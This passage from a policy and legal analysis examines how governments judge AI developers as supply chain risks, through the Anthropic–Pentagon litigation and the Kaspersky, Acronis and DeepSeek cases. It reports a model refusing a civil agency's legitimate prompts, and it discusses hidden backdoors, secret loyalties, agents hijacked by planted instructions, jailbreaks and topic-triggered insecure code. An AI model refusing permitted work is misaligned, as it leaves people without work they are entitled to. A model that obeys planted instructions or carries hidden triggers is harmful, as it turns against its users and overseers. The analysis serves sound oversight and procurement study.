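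The complaint about active operations concerned a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to one of the department's software vendors. Media reports that Anthropic put into the record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the operation's use of Claude, and Amodei confirmed to the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

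The government changed its position on Anthropic's power over Claude within days. Michael said in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His March 24 declaration dealt only with the risk in model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They had good reason to retreat, because the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company had no such access.

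The remaining claim, about updates, is more plausible. If Anthropic trained a version of Claude with a hidden fault, that version would reach the department by the normal route, as the tampered Orion updates reached SolarWinds' customers. But Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model as SolarWinds patched Orion. It has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before the department approves it. The department also controls when to deploy a new model. Judge Lin noted that the administrative record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The government had also announced an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

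Research supports the government's argument better than its own record did. Lamerton and Roger's experiments on secret loyalties suggest that a department testing Claude only by sending it prompts could miss something Anthropic had deliberately hidden in it. But the same is true of any other developer's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

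### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010, when it was worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It passed Section 4713 in 2018. The two sections use much of the same wording to define supply chain risk.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | "an *adversary*" | "*any person*" |
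| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise *subvert*" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, *extract data*, or otherwise *manipulate*" |
| What they may do it to | The design, integrity or operation, among other things, of a *national security system* | The design, integrity or operation, among other things, of *covered information technology products* |
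| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise *degrade*" how the system works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise *manipulate*" how the product works |

Both definitions cover what someone "may" do, so the government can act before an attack. Both begin with sabotage and the malicious introduction of an unwanted function. Anthropic had done neither, and the government did not claim that it had. Each definition also ends with more general words, so the courts had to decide how far those words extend beyond the two examples, and whose actions the definitions cover.

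Even if a developer's limits meet the definition of a supply chain risk, the Secretary can make a designation under either statute only after also finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### What makes a supplier an adversary

Michael's memorandum argued that Anthropic met the definition of supply chain risk in Section 3252 because, by restricting the military beyond what the law required, it was seeking "an operational veto". Judge Lin rejected this reading. In her view, the text is directed at covert acts and hacks, not at an openly stated position on contract terms. She cited a 2010 Senate report that raised concerns about counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers. She also cited the department's own 2012 instructions, which described the danger as sabotage or subversion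 by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

In court, the government relied more on a prediction about what Anthropic might do. Its lawyer Eric Hamilton told a hearing that, instead of just raising concerns, Anthropic might "manipulate the software" so that it would not work as the department expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. This argument fits Section 3252 much better, because secretly altering a model to frustrate a military operation would be sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the company's reasons were sincere.

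The government cited Anthropic's hostile public statements and its questions about how the department had used Claude as evidence that the company might poison its models. Judge Lin could not see how they supported that conclusion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, one of its employees had asked about one operation and done nothing more, and the negotiations had been cordial for months. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

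Under Section 3252, the adversary can be someone other than the supplier. If a foreign intelligence service had penetrated an innocent AI company, as Russia's did with SolarWinds, the government could rely on the risk from that service. The case against Anthropic involved no such outside party, so it depended on the company itself being a potential saboteur.

After the government dropped its claim about access and conceded that Claude was technically no worse than its rivals, its case depended on trust. Its lawyers argued that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". They also told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, as quoted in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). It is reasonable to argue that a buyer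 that cannot check a product has to rely more on the people who made it, so a breakdown in relations with them is relevant to security.

Judge Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could add unwanted functions to an update undetected. If distrust were enough to make one of them an adversary, the Secretary could apply the label to anyone he found arrogant or difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into Section 3252 would mean nothing. She accepted that the department could stop buying from a company it did not trust. The government also argued that courts owe particular deference to its predictions about supply chain risk. Lin replied that even the greatest deference would not be enough without some articulable reason to suspect covert sabotage.

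Officials' behaviour also made it harder to believe they feared that Anthropic would sabotage its products. Michael sent his hopeful email two days after calling Anthropic a hostile company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. A government might reasonably want a company's help with cyber defence while refusing to depend on it in combat. But according to Judge Lin, the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such help from a company it thought might sabotage its products.

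Fifteen outside parties or groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal, including former service secretaries and employees of OpenAI and Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote the only outside brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also criticised the California ruling. He agreed with Judge Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a real problem for the department and a reason to look for another supplier, but it does not explain how a company that openly reserves control becomes an adversary.

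### Whether training a model is "manipulating" it

Section 4713 did not require the government to show that an adversary was involved. Each step in the majority's reasoning is open to challenge. The majority said that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, "manipulates" the product's design and operation. It considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant and concluded that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Claude would fail it during an operation.

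Nobody disputes that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. According to RedState, Katsas concluded that manipulation was therefore a "certainty" and more than a risk. It is less clear whether training had anything to do with the two disputed limits. Judge Lin found that the limits on the department's work with Claude Gov, the national security version, were purely contractual. She also described three layers of protection for commercial Claude, "some of which also exist on Claude Gov". One of the three is training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Claude Gov may therefore refuse some requests because of its training, but that does not mean it would refuse the two uses that the contract prohibited.

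A contractual ban on certain uses restricts the customer, and only a very broad reading would call it manipulation of the product. If an officer used Claude Gov for a prohibited purpose, the model might do exactly what the officer asked, and Anthropic could only complain of a breach. The majority considered contractual and built-in limits together. It found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

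The clearest example of a trained limit getting in an agency's way comes from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused prompts in 2025. The government's lawyers in California referred to these refusals repeatedly. They show that training can deny a government user a legitimate function without anyone intending it. They also suggest that repairs can take time, because Anthropic was still describing the problem as "almost resolved" in its emails with Michael, which began in December. A delay of that length could be serious in wartime. But the CDC was using the general commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, so its experience is weak evidence of how the military's version behaves. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the repair. There was also no evidence of malice, so the refusals could support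 a designation only under a statute that applies regardless of motive.

"Manipulate" can mean to handle something skillfully or to control someone by underhand means. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude falls within the plain meaning of the word, and that neither use of "manipulate" in the definition always implies bad intent. Anthropic had argued that the references to sabotage and malice show that Congress was concerned throughout the provision with dangers such as malicious code and compromised foreign technology.

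Henderson relied on a common rule for interpreting lists, under which a general phrase at the end covers things of the same kind as the examples before it. A ban on "knives, daggers or other implements" in a courtroom would not normally be taken to include pencils. On this approach "otherwise manipulate" reaches only conduct that is intentionally subversive or deceptive. In her view a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", a phrase quoted by Formosa Deportiva, is not a supply chain risk under the statute. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which appears to be a slip for "did not".)

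The rest of the list gives each side some support. "Extract data" does not necessarily imply malice, which supports the majority's reading, since a company may collect a customer's data carelessly or for ordinary commercial reasons. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item when it could have attached it to all of them. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate shaping of a product, "maliciously" adds nothing, because a developer that introduced an unwanted function for innocent reasons would still be covered by "manipulate". According to the National Law Review's summary, Henderson objected that the majority effectively read the statute's references to hostile and deceptive conduct out of it. This is the dissent's best textual point, because courts generally try to give effect to every word of a statute.

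The broad reading would also cover ordinary business practices. The National Law Review points out that a company able to cut off an online service for non-payment could "deny" the government its use, and that any developer able to send out updates could "manipulate" an application. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them would meet the definition. The majority's defenders can reply that the other conditions still apply, and that no Secretary could plausibly call exclusion necessary over an ordinary billing clause. Those conditions offer some protection, but they depend largely on the Secretary's judgment, which courts review with deference. Henderson warned that the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith, if officials disliked the restrictions.

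RedState reports that Katsas accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the majority read the statute as concerning what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. This reading makes practical sense, because a developer's good intentions don't protect soldiers who rely on a model that refuses an order during a battle. Supply chain specialists also count accidents and careless flaws as risks, as the NIST guide does.

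Henderson's reading covers a developer that secretly trains a model to do poor work on weapons research, even if its motive is admirable, because the developer is deceiving its customer. Her reading does not cover a developer that announces its limits before the customer signs, because the customer can then plan around them or buy elsewhere. The majority's reading treats both developers alike.

According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the statute. The department's best evidence was three facts taken together: the model was trained to refuse some tasks, the supplier would not accept "all lawful uses", and an executive had asked a question about a live operation. A military planner does not need proof of sabotage to worry about depending on such a supplier. But Anthropic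 had worked under the same limits for years and received positive feedback from government customers, and the department can test each model and keep using the one it has.

How persuasive this evidence is depends partly on what it has to prove. Hamilton had described a fear that Anthropic would secretly change Claude in future, which would be manipulation even on Henderson's reading if there were evidence for it. The majority did not need to predict secret changes, because it treated the training Anthropic had already done openly as manipulation. It then had to decide only whether the Secretary could reasonably regard the result as dangerous, and it considered it part of his job to balance the risks of new technology.

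### Why the appeals court saw no conflict

According to the National Law Review, the appeals court held that "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252 convey hostile intent more clearly than "any person" and "manipulate" in the other definition, and accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no such intent on Anthropic's part. It did not say that she had misread Section 3252. Both courts took Anthropic to be acting in good faith, but good faith was decisive only under Section 3252. A supplier can therefore fall outside that section's definition and inside the other on the same facts.

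The difference in statutory wording reconciles the results, but some of Judge Lin's reasoning may apply under both statutes. She relied on the words about sabotage and malice as well as on "adversary". Congress repeated the words about sabotage and malice in Section 4713, and Henderson drew much the same conclusion from them as Lin had. The difference in wording also cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the department's motive. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority in Washington attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute.

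In practice the government needs only one valid designation. Judge Lin's ruling removed the one under Section 3252, but according to a later article in the National Law Review, contractors must still comply with the one under Section 4713 unless a court or the department changes it. If the full appeals court rehears the case and adopts Henderson's reading, the government will have to show a risk of subversive or deceptive conduct, with better evidence than it gave Lin.

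## Criteria for classifying a developer as a risk

Even a broad statute leaves officials to decide which suppliers to exclude. Six criteria recur in the official rules and the best-known cases: who can give the supplier orders, whether it can alter the product after delivery, what its record suggests about its intentions, how well it guards its own systems, how much the buyer depends on it, and whether anyone can reduce the risk. Which of these criteria officials choose can determine the outcome of a case before anyone examines the company.

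### Six criteria and the evidence for each

The easiest criterion to document is ownership and legal compulsion. Share registers show who controls a company, and statutes show what its home government can demand. A supplier meets this criterion if a foreign government could order it to hand over data or change its product and it has no practical way to refuse. This evidence is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that such an order is possible.

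One criterion is whether the developer can alter a product after delivery, which depends more on how the product is delivered than on the company. An official would look at who can install updates, what network connections the product keeps open and what else it can access on the buyer's machines. A developer that serves a model from its own cloud clearly meets the criterion, and one whose customer has downloaded the weights does not. The criterion does not cover anything the developer put into the model before delivery.

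Evidence of bad intent would include past sabotage, false statements to customers, or internal instructions to conceal a function. Such evidence is rare, and outsiders seldom see it. A clean record is weaker evidence of good intent if the company has never had an occasion to misbehave. An open disagreement with the buyer shows that the two want different things, but it does not show that the supplier would deceive anyone.

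A developer with poor security practices may unintentionally deliver a compromised model. Auditors can check who is able to change the post-training data, whether the company records those changes and how quickly it notices an intruder. OpenAI's delay in identifying its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face would count against it under this criterion, although nobody has suggested that the company wanted the attack.

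An agency can measure its dependence on a supplier by counting acceptable substitutes, estimating how long a switch would take and listing the work that would stop in the meantime. Heavy dependence increases the harm a supplier could cause, but not the likelihood of harm.

The last criterion is how much risk would remain after reasonable precautions. The buyer might isolate the product, test each new version or inspect the supplier's work, as Britain did with Huawei's equipment at a special evaluation centre. It might also require a foreign owner to agree to give up some control. A precaution should count only if it blocks the specific way harm could occur, and isolating the network, for example, does nothing about a backdoor already in the model's weights.

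Ownership and intent mainly indicate threat, technical access and security practice indicate vulnerability, and dependence determines how serious the consequences would be. The US Department of Commerce already uses a similar scheme when it reviews deals involving foreign technology. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), the department must consider the threat, the nature of the vulnerability and whether another measure could mitigate the risk.

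### What American and European officials must consider

Under FASCSA, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, can recommend that agencies stop buying a product or remove it from their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence then decide whether to issue orders for the systems under their authority. The council's rule, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Regulations* (2021), lists eleven factors for judging a supplier. The European Commission's January 2026 proposal to replace the EU's Cybersecurity Act has the narrower purpose of dealing with "non-technical" risks, which CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* describes as arising at least partly from dependencies and points of influence rather than flaws in code or hardware.

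| Criterion | Council's factors | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and compulsion | Foreign control, ties and laws, in more detail than any other factor | The central test |
| Ability to alter the product later | Access to data, system privileges and the setting in which the buyer uses the product | Considered as a way in which foreign influence could cause harm |
| Intent or record | No separate factor, but officials may consider any relevant information | The foreign country's history of cyberattacks |
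| Security practice | Integrity of the product and its supply chain, and known vulnerabilities | Mainly a matter for technical certification |
| Buyer's dependence | Effects on missions and agency functions | Concentration among a few suppliers, when identifying key assets |
| Reducing the risk | What the supplier or the government can do to mitigate it | Mitigation measures or restrictions after designation |

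The council has no formula for combining its factors. It considers those it finds relevant and may add others, so two panels could reasonably disagree about the same company. The rule does not allow foreign ownership alone to justify an order against an otherwise qualified supplier. Officials may still consider whether the country is a foreign adversary, where the supplier and its component makers do their work, what personal ties its staff have with a foreign government, and which laws apply to them.

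One factor covers the supplier's ability "to produce and deliver covered articles as expected". A model that refuses necessary work could count against its developer under this factor, whatever the developer's nationality or motive. This would describe the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic more naturally than a claim of sabotage. The council would still need to find a supply chain risk as the statute defines it. Hegseth acted under a separate power, Section 4713, and did not use the council's process.

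The credibility of the information also matters for all six criteria. A leaked document, a rival's allegation and a confirmed intrusion should not carry the same weight. The rule requires the council to carry out due diligence, which may include checking how reliable its information is. The council must also include any significant contrary evidence in a recommendation. If it recommends an order, it must explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why they were not reasonably available.

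The council is less clear about how to weigh an agency's dependence on a supplier. Its rule mentions market alternatives when describing the information agencies should share, but does not make them a separate factor in judging a supplier. The omission is understandable because dependence can be a reason either to remove a supplier or to keep it. If an agency relies on a compromised model for intelligence analysis, leaving it in place is dangerous, but so is removing it before a replacement works.

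European officials would first consider a country's laws on access to data and supply chain components, its cybersecurity policies and its history of cyberattacks, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*. The Commission could designate a country whose risks are "serious and structural", according to Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*, and then identify high-risk suppliers by their relationship with it. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) says a designation would cover any entities that the country controls.

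Officials would separately decide which technology to protect. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* explains that something may be a "key ICT (information and communications technology) asset" because it performs essential or sensitive functions, because an incident could cause serious disruption or expose data, or because the buyer depends on too few suppliers. Dependence therefore helps determine which assets the restrictions cover, while the choice of suppliers to restrict is based on foreign influence. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* explains that, after coordinated risk assessments, the Commission could impose mitigation measures or restrict a supplier's involvement.

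The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* describes a proposal that covers 18 critical sectors and would make it compulsory to reduce the risk from high-risk suppliers in mobile networks. The EU has most experience of this approach in mobile networks, through its earlier "toolbox" for 5G security. A frontier model used in a hospital or power company could raise the same concern about foreign influence, but the harm would come about differently. A telecoms manufacturer often maintains its equipment for years, while a developer that has released its model's weights may have no further contact with the buyer.

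Under this test, a European developer free of foreign influence could not be a high-risk supplier, even if its security were poor or its contracts barred important uses. An American developer could be a high-risk supplier only if the Commission first decided that the United States posed the necessary kind of risk. Starting with the country makes sense for problems such as state pressure on telecoms companies, but other rules would have to cover the risks that domestic developers pose.

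### Kaspersky: compulsion combined with access

Officials can exclude a supplier without proving that it has done harm, as the US did with Kaspersky, an antivirus company headquartered in Moscow. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. It used its power to protect federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" security threat, vulnerability or risk. Congress passed a broader ban that December, which took full effect in October 2018.

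Jeanette Manfra, an assistant secretary, gave a congressional committee three reasons for considering Kaspersky a risk. Some of the company's officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to compel the company's help and intercept communications on Russian networks, and antivirus software has broad access to the machines it protects. The first two reasons concern ownership and compulsion, and the third concerns technical access. Together, they explain how the Russian government could reach American government computers through Kaspersky's software. An outside expert told the same committee that Russia could exploit the software even without the company's willing participation.

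Kaspersky Lab pointed out in its court filings that Manfra had also testified that the government had no conclusive evidence that the company had helped anyone breach a federal system. The company, which was arguing its own case, added that Homeland Security's final decision confirmed this. The courts did not need to find a past breach to uphold the ban. The government would have had a weak case if the test had been based on the supplier's record.

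Kaspersky sued, claiming that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in November 2018. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) wrote that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". He considered removing the products a reasonable response, given the "not insignificant probability" that Russia could use them to compromise federal systems and the size of the potential harm.

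Kaspersky also argued that many other technology companies did business in Russia. Tatel answered that Congress could reasonably see a difference in degree and kind, and that Kaspersky had identified no other product as vulnerable to malicious exploitation as its own. His answer depends on the combination of criteria, because many other companies had offices in Russia and every antivirus vendor had deep access to its users' systems.

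The Kaspersky ruling has limits as a precedent for AI. The court considered whether Congress was punishing Kaspersky and did not decide how dangerous the company was. It dismissed the separate challenge to the 2017 directive because overturning the directive would not have helped Kaspersky while Congress's broader ban remained. The judges also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of Kaspersky's products and that other customers could still buy them.

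The Commerce Department's *Final Determination* (2024) barred Kaspersky from making new agreements to supply antivirus and cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States starting July 20, 2024, and from providing updates starting September 29. The Justice Department had referred the matter almost three years earlier. Commerce subpoenaed the company, met its representatives and let it respond to a preliminary decision. Kaspersky did not dispute that Russian law required it to comply with requests from the Federal Security Service, the main successor to the KGB.

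Commerce described technical access more fully than Manfra had. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where it can reach everything on a machine. The company could use that access to collect files or install malware. It could also withhold from a chosen customer an update that protects against a new virus, leaving no malicious code for an investigator to find.

A threat to withhold updates is more serious from an antivirus company than from a frontier AI developer. Antivirus software soon misses new viruses if it isn't updated, while a customer's existing AI model would keep working as before if its developer withheld a new one. Officials who apply the Kaspersky reasoning to AI should therefore ask how quickly a particular model would become unsafe or useless if its developer stopped improving it.

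Kaspersky proposed changes to its American operations and staffing, along with several technical controls. Commerce rejected them because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems behind the product, and because company leaders could alter internal data policies at will. It also noted that none of the technical and operational measures for protecting Americans' data would be "completely effective". That would be too strict as a general standard, since hardly any security measure is completely effective. The objection about Russian access is much stronger because the proposals would have left that access in place.

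The ban did not cover Kaspersky's threat reports, training and consulting where these were purely informational or educational. These services had the same owner and fell under the same Russian law as the antivirus software. The obvious difference is that a report has no privileged access to the reader's computer. So although Commerce had power over the case because Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction, it set the ban's scope by what a product could do.

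### Acronis: an order without a public reason

The first known order under the council's process was against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data protection products. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) dates the order to September 15, 2025. The order barred the intelligence agencies from buying the company's products and required them to remove those they already had, including from systems that hold some of the most sensitive intelligence. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) calls it the first *public* order, which is more careful because the council's rule allows orders to be published but does not require it.

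National Law Review, which dates the publication to September 18, reported that the order was indefinite and gave no reason for the exclusion. The rule requires the responsible official to review each order at least once a year, so an indefinite order need not be permanent. It also forbids orders based solely on a qualified supplier's foreign ownership. If officials followed the rule, they had some reason beyond Acronis's Swiss ownership.

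People outside the process cannot tell from the published order what that reason was. Officials may have found influence by a hostile government, a weakness in the software, or something else. The company may know more, because the rule entitles a supplier to learn the criteria the council relied on and as much of the supporting information as security allows. Secrecy may be justified to protect an intelligence source, but it means that other suppliers cannot learn from the order what to avoid, and researchers cannot use the case as evidence that any particular criterion works.

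### DeepSeek: one developer, several risks

In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan told their government agencies not to use DeepSeek. The case for such bans is strongest for DeepSeek's own app and website. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports that the company stores prompts, responses and device data on servers in China. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* adds that Chinese law requires cooperation with the country's intelligence agencies. A civil servant who pastes a confidential document into the app therefore creates a risk like the one officials saw in Kaspersky, because a foreign government can compel the company that holds the data.

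This reasoning does not apply to weights that a government runs on an isolated machine. The remaining danger there is that the company or an intruder put something harmful into the model before release. Officials can still decide that this danger is too great, but the company's data storage is not evidence of it.

The word "backdoor" can cause confusion. The Center for Internet Security repeats a claim that researchers found an apparently deliberate backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with direct links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. CSIS describes code on DeepSeek's sign-up and login page that is linked to the telecoms company China Mobile. Both probably refer to the same discovery. If so, the discovery concerns DeepSeek's website and is not evidence of a trigger hidden in the model's weights.

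In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests AI models, published the most prominent US evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results, which cover performance, cost and security. Higher cost or weaker programming performance may make a model a bad purchase, but neither is evidence of tampering.

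The most relevant tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. This is a serious weakness for an agency that wants to give a model access to its files, although the ratio alone does not show how often an attack would succeed.

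CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which uses prompts written to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The danger comes mainly from users who want help with something harmful. Hijacking is the greater concern for a government buyer, because an outsider can make an honest employee's agent act against the agency.

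DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. That could reflect deliberate training, filtered data or the ordinary influence of Chinese source material. Whatever the cause, a buyer has reason to avoid these models for political analysis, but the comparison gives little information about how they would behave on other tasks, such as writing hospital software.

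These results support a finding about security practice, but they do not establish whether anyone deliberately weakened the model. Any attacker can exploit a model that follows planted instructions, including criminals and China's rivals. Hurried or inexpensive post-training could produce the same weakness. NIST's summary describes no search for hidden triggers, and broad benchmark scores would be unlikely to reveal one.

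Officials did not always separate those questions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation confirmed earlier warnings about Chinese models in general. NIST is part of Lutnick's department, which also wants American AI to dominate the market. That interest is a reason to consider the measurements separately from politicians' conclusions, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

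Later evidence makes the generalisation look weaker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against a new model from another Chinese developer. The tests covered four malicious tasks, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. When an automated system devised attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than closed US ones. Governments might therefore classify Z.ai and DeepSeek differently if they judged developers by their models' resistance to hijacking instead of by nationality.

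CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, and warned that results on that service might differ. This is the right method for a buyer that plans to run the model itself, but it cannot show what a developer might do with prompts sent to its own service, or whether users there receive a different version of the model.

In November 2025, FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) described research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek models tended to write flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. This is the strongest public sign of a problem more specific than poor security, because a harmful change that appears only in response to certain words looks much like a backdoor.

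The insecure code could also be an accident. If post-training taught the model to avoid these subjects, the avoidance might have disrupted its work on unrelated tasks in the same prompt. Investigators could look for evidence of intent, such as training examples that paired the subjects with insecure code, or flaws that a particular attacker could reliably exploit. Without such evidence, the observed behaviour doesn't support the word "intentionally" in FDD's title. Either way, a buyer that writes software for the groups concerned has good reason to avoid the model.

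### How the choice of criteria changes the ranking

Three hypothetical companies supply AI models to the same government agency. The first is foreign-owned, and its home government can compel it, but the agency runs the downloaded weights on its own machines. The second is domestic and openly prohibits certain uses of its model, which runs on an isolated government network. The third is domestic, sets no such limits, and serves its model from its own cloud. It has discovered an intruder in its systems and does not yet know what the intruder changed.

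Suppose the agency has a ready substitute for the foreign model, would need months to replace the limited one, and could replace the third with moderate effort. An official scores each supplier from 0 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern).

| Criterion | Foreign-owned | Openly limited | Breached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ownership and compulsion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability to alter the model later | 0 | 1 | 3 |
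| Intent or record | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts about security practice | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Buyer's dependence | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Risk left after precautions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 10 |

If the criteria are weighted equally, the breached supplier is the greatest concern. An official who considers only ownership would rank the foreign supplier first, and one who considers intent and dependence would rank the openly limited supplier first.

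| What the official counts | Foreign-owned | Openly limited | Breached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ownership only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Later alteration and security practice | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Intent and dependence | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All six, with ownership counted twice | 11 | 7 | 10 |

The individual scores are also debatable. The limited supplier receives 1 for intent because it disagrees with the buyer but has deceived nobody. An official who regards any refusal as a sign of hostility might give it 3, which would raise its total to 9 and move it above the foreign supplier, even though the model is the same.

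Another weakness of adding scores is that the total can be high even when there is no threat, no vulnerability or no serious consequence, and therefore almost no risk. An official could instead use the higher of the ownership and intent scores as the threat score and the higher of the access and security scores as the vulnerability score, then multiply the threat, vulnerability and dependence scores. The foreign supplier would score 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the limited supplier 1 × 1 × 3 = 3.

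The breached supplier would score 0 × 3 × 2 = 0, which is absurd. The threat is the intruder, and a score based on the company's ownership and intent leaves the intruder out. If the official gives the intruder a threat score of 3, the result becomes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Rules that focus on a supplier's nationality or loyalty can lead to the same mistake with an honest domestic company such as SolarWinds.

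The intended use also matters. The foreign model may be acceptable for translating public documents but too risky for choosing military targets. If the second supplier prohibits a use the agency needs, the agency should find another model for that job, but the prohibition does not make the existing model dangerous for permitted work. The first supplier cannot easily change its owner's country, whereas the third supplier's position could improve within weeks if investigators established that the intruder never reached the training systems or the weights.

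### Trust as a criterion

Officials sometimes reduce these criteria to whether they trust the supplier. They have a reasonable argument, because a buyer that cannot fully inspect a model has to rely on its makers. It would be foolish to ignore a supplier's evasive answers just because nobody had proved sabotage.

Courts have accepted the need for early action. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), a ruling that the D.C. Circuit later upheld, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the security of government networks depended on the ability "to act swiftly against perceived threats". Experienced officials may also know things they cannot publish. At a Senate hearing in 2017, six heads of US intelligence agencies all said they would not install Kaspersky's software on their own computers. Their agreement was useful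 evidence, even for people who could not see all the information behind it.

A supplier can respond to a specific concern by cutting a network connection, repairing a weakness or challenging a mistaken claim about its owner. If officials classify it as a risk only because they distrust it, the supplier cannot show that they should trust it, a court has little to review, and other companies cannot tell what conduct would put their own contracts at risk. Judge Lin raised this concern in the Anthropic case when she warned that the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult.

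A trust test may also make suppliers less honest. If officials treat a company's open statement of its limits as a sign of disloyalty, the next company has an incentive to say less during negotiations. Officials can also wrongly trust a supplier as easily as they can wrongly distrust one. Orion's customers installed its tampered updates because they trusted the vendor.

A government can act before harm is proven and still base its decision on evidence of risk, so the need to act early does not settle the argument in favour of trust. Homeland Security did not have to prove that Kaspersky had betrayed a customer, but it could point to Russian law, the company's ties and the software's access. Kaspersky could dispute those facts or propose ways to change them, although its proposals failed.

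Officials can also base distrust of a developer on specific evidence. They might record that it gave false answers about its training data, refused an inspection it had agreed to, or changed a model without telling the customer. They should also be able to name a change that would lead them to reconsider. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a clear condition, which was to accept "all lawful uses". Accepting it would have changed what the military was permitted to do with Claude, but not Anthropic's technical ability to tamper with the next version.

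## Government visibility into how a model is made

An official who wants evidence about tampering, not just trust, has to find out how the developer made the model. Developers already keep many of the relevant records, because engineers need them to restart a crashed training run or work out why a new version performs worse than the last. A government could ask for these records, but no single one covers every kind of tampering, and several are of little use until somebody has a specific suspicion to check.

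### What each record could reveal

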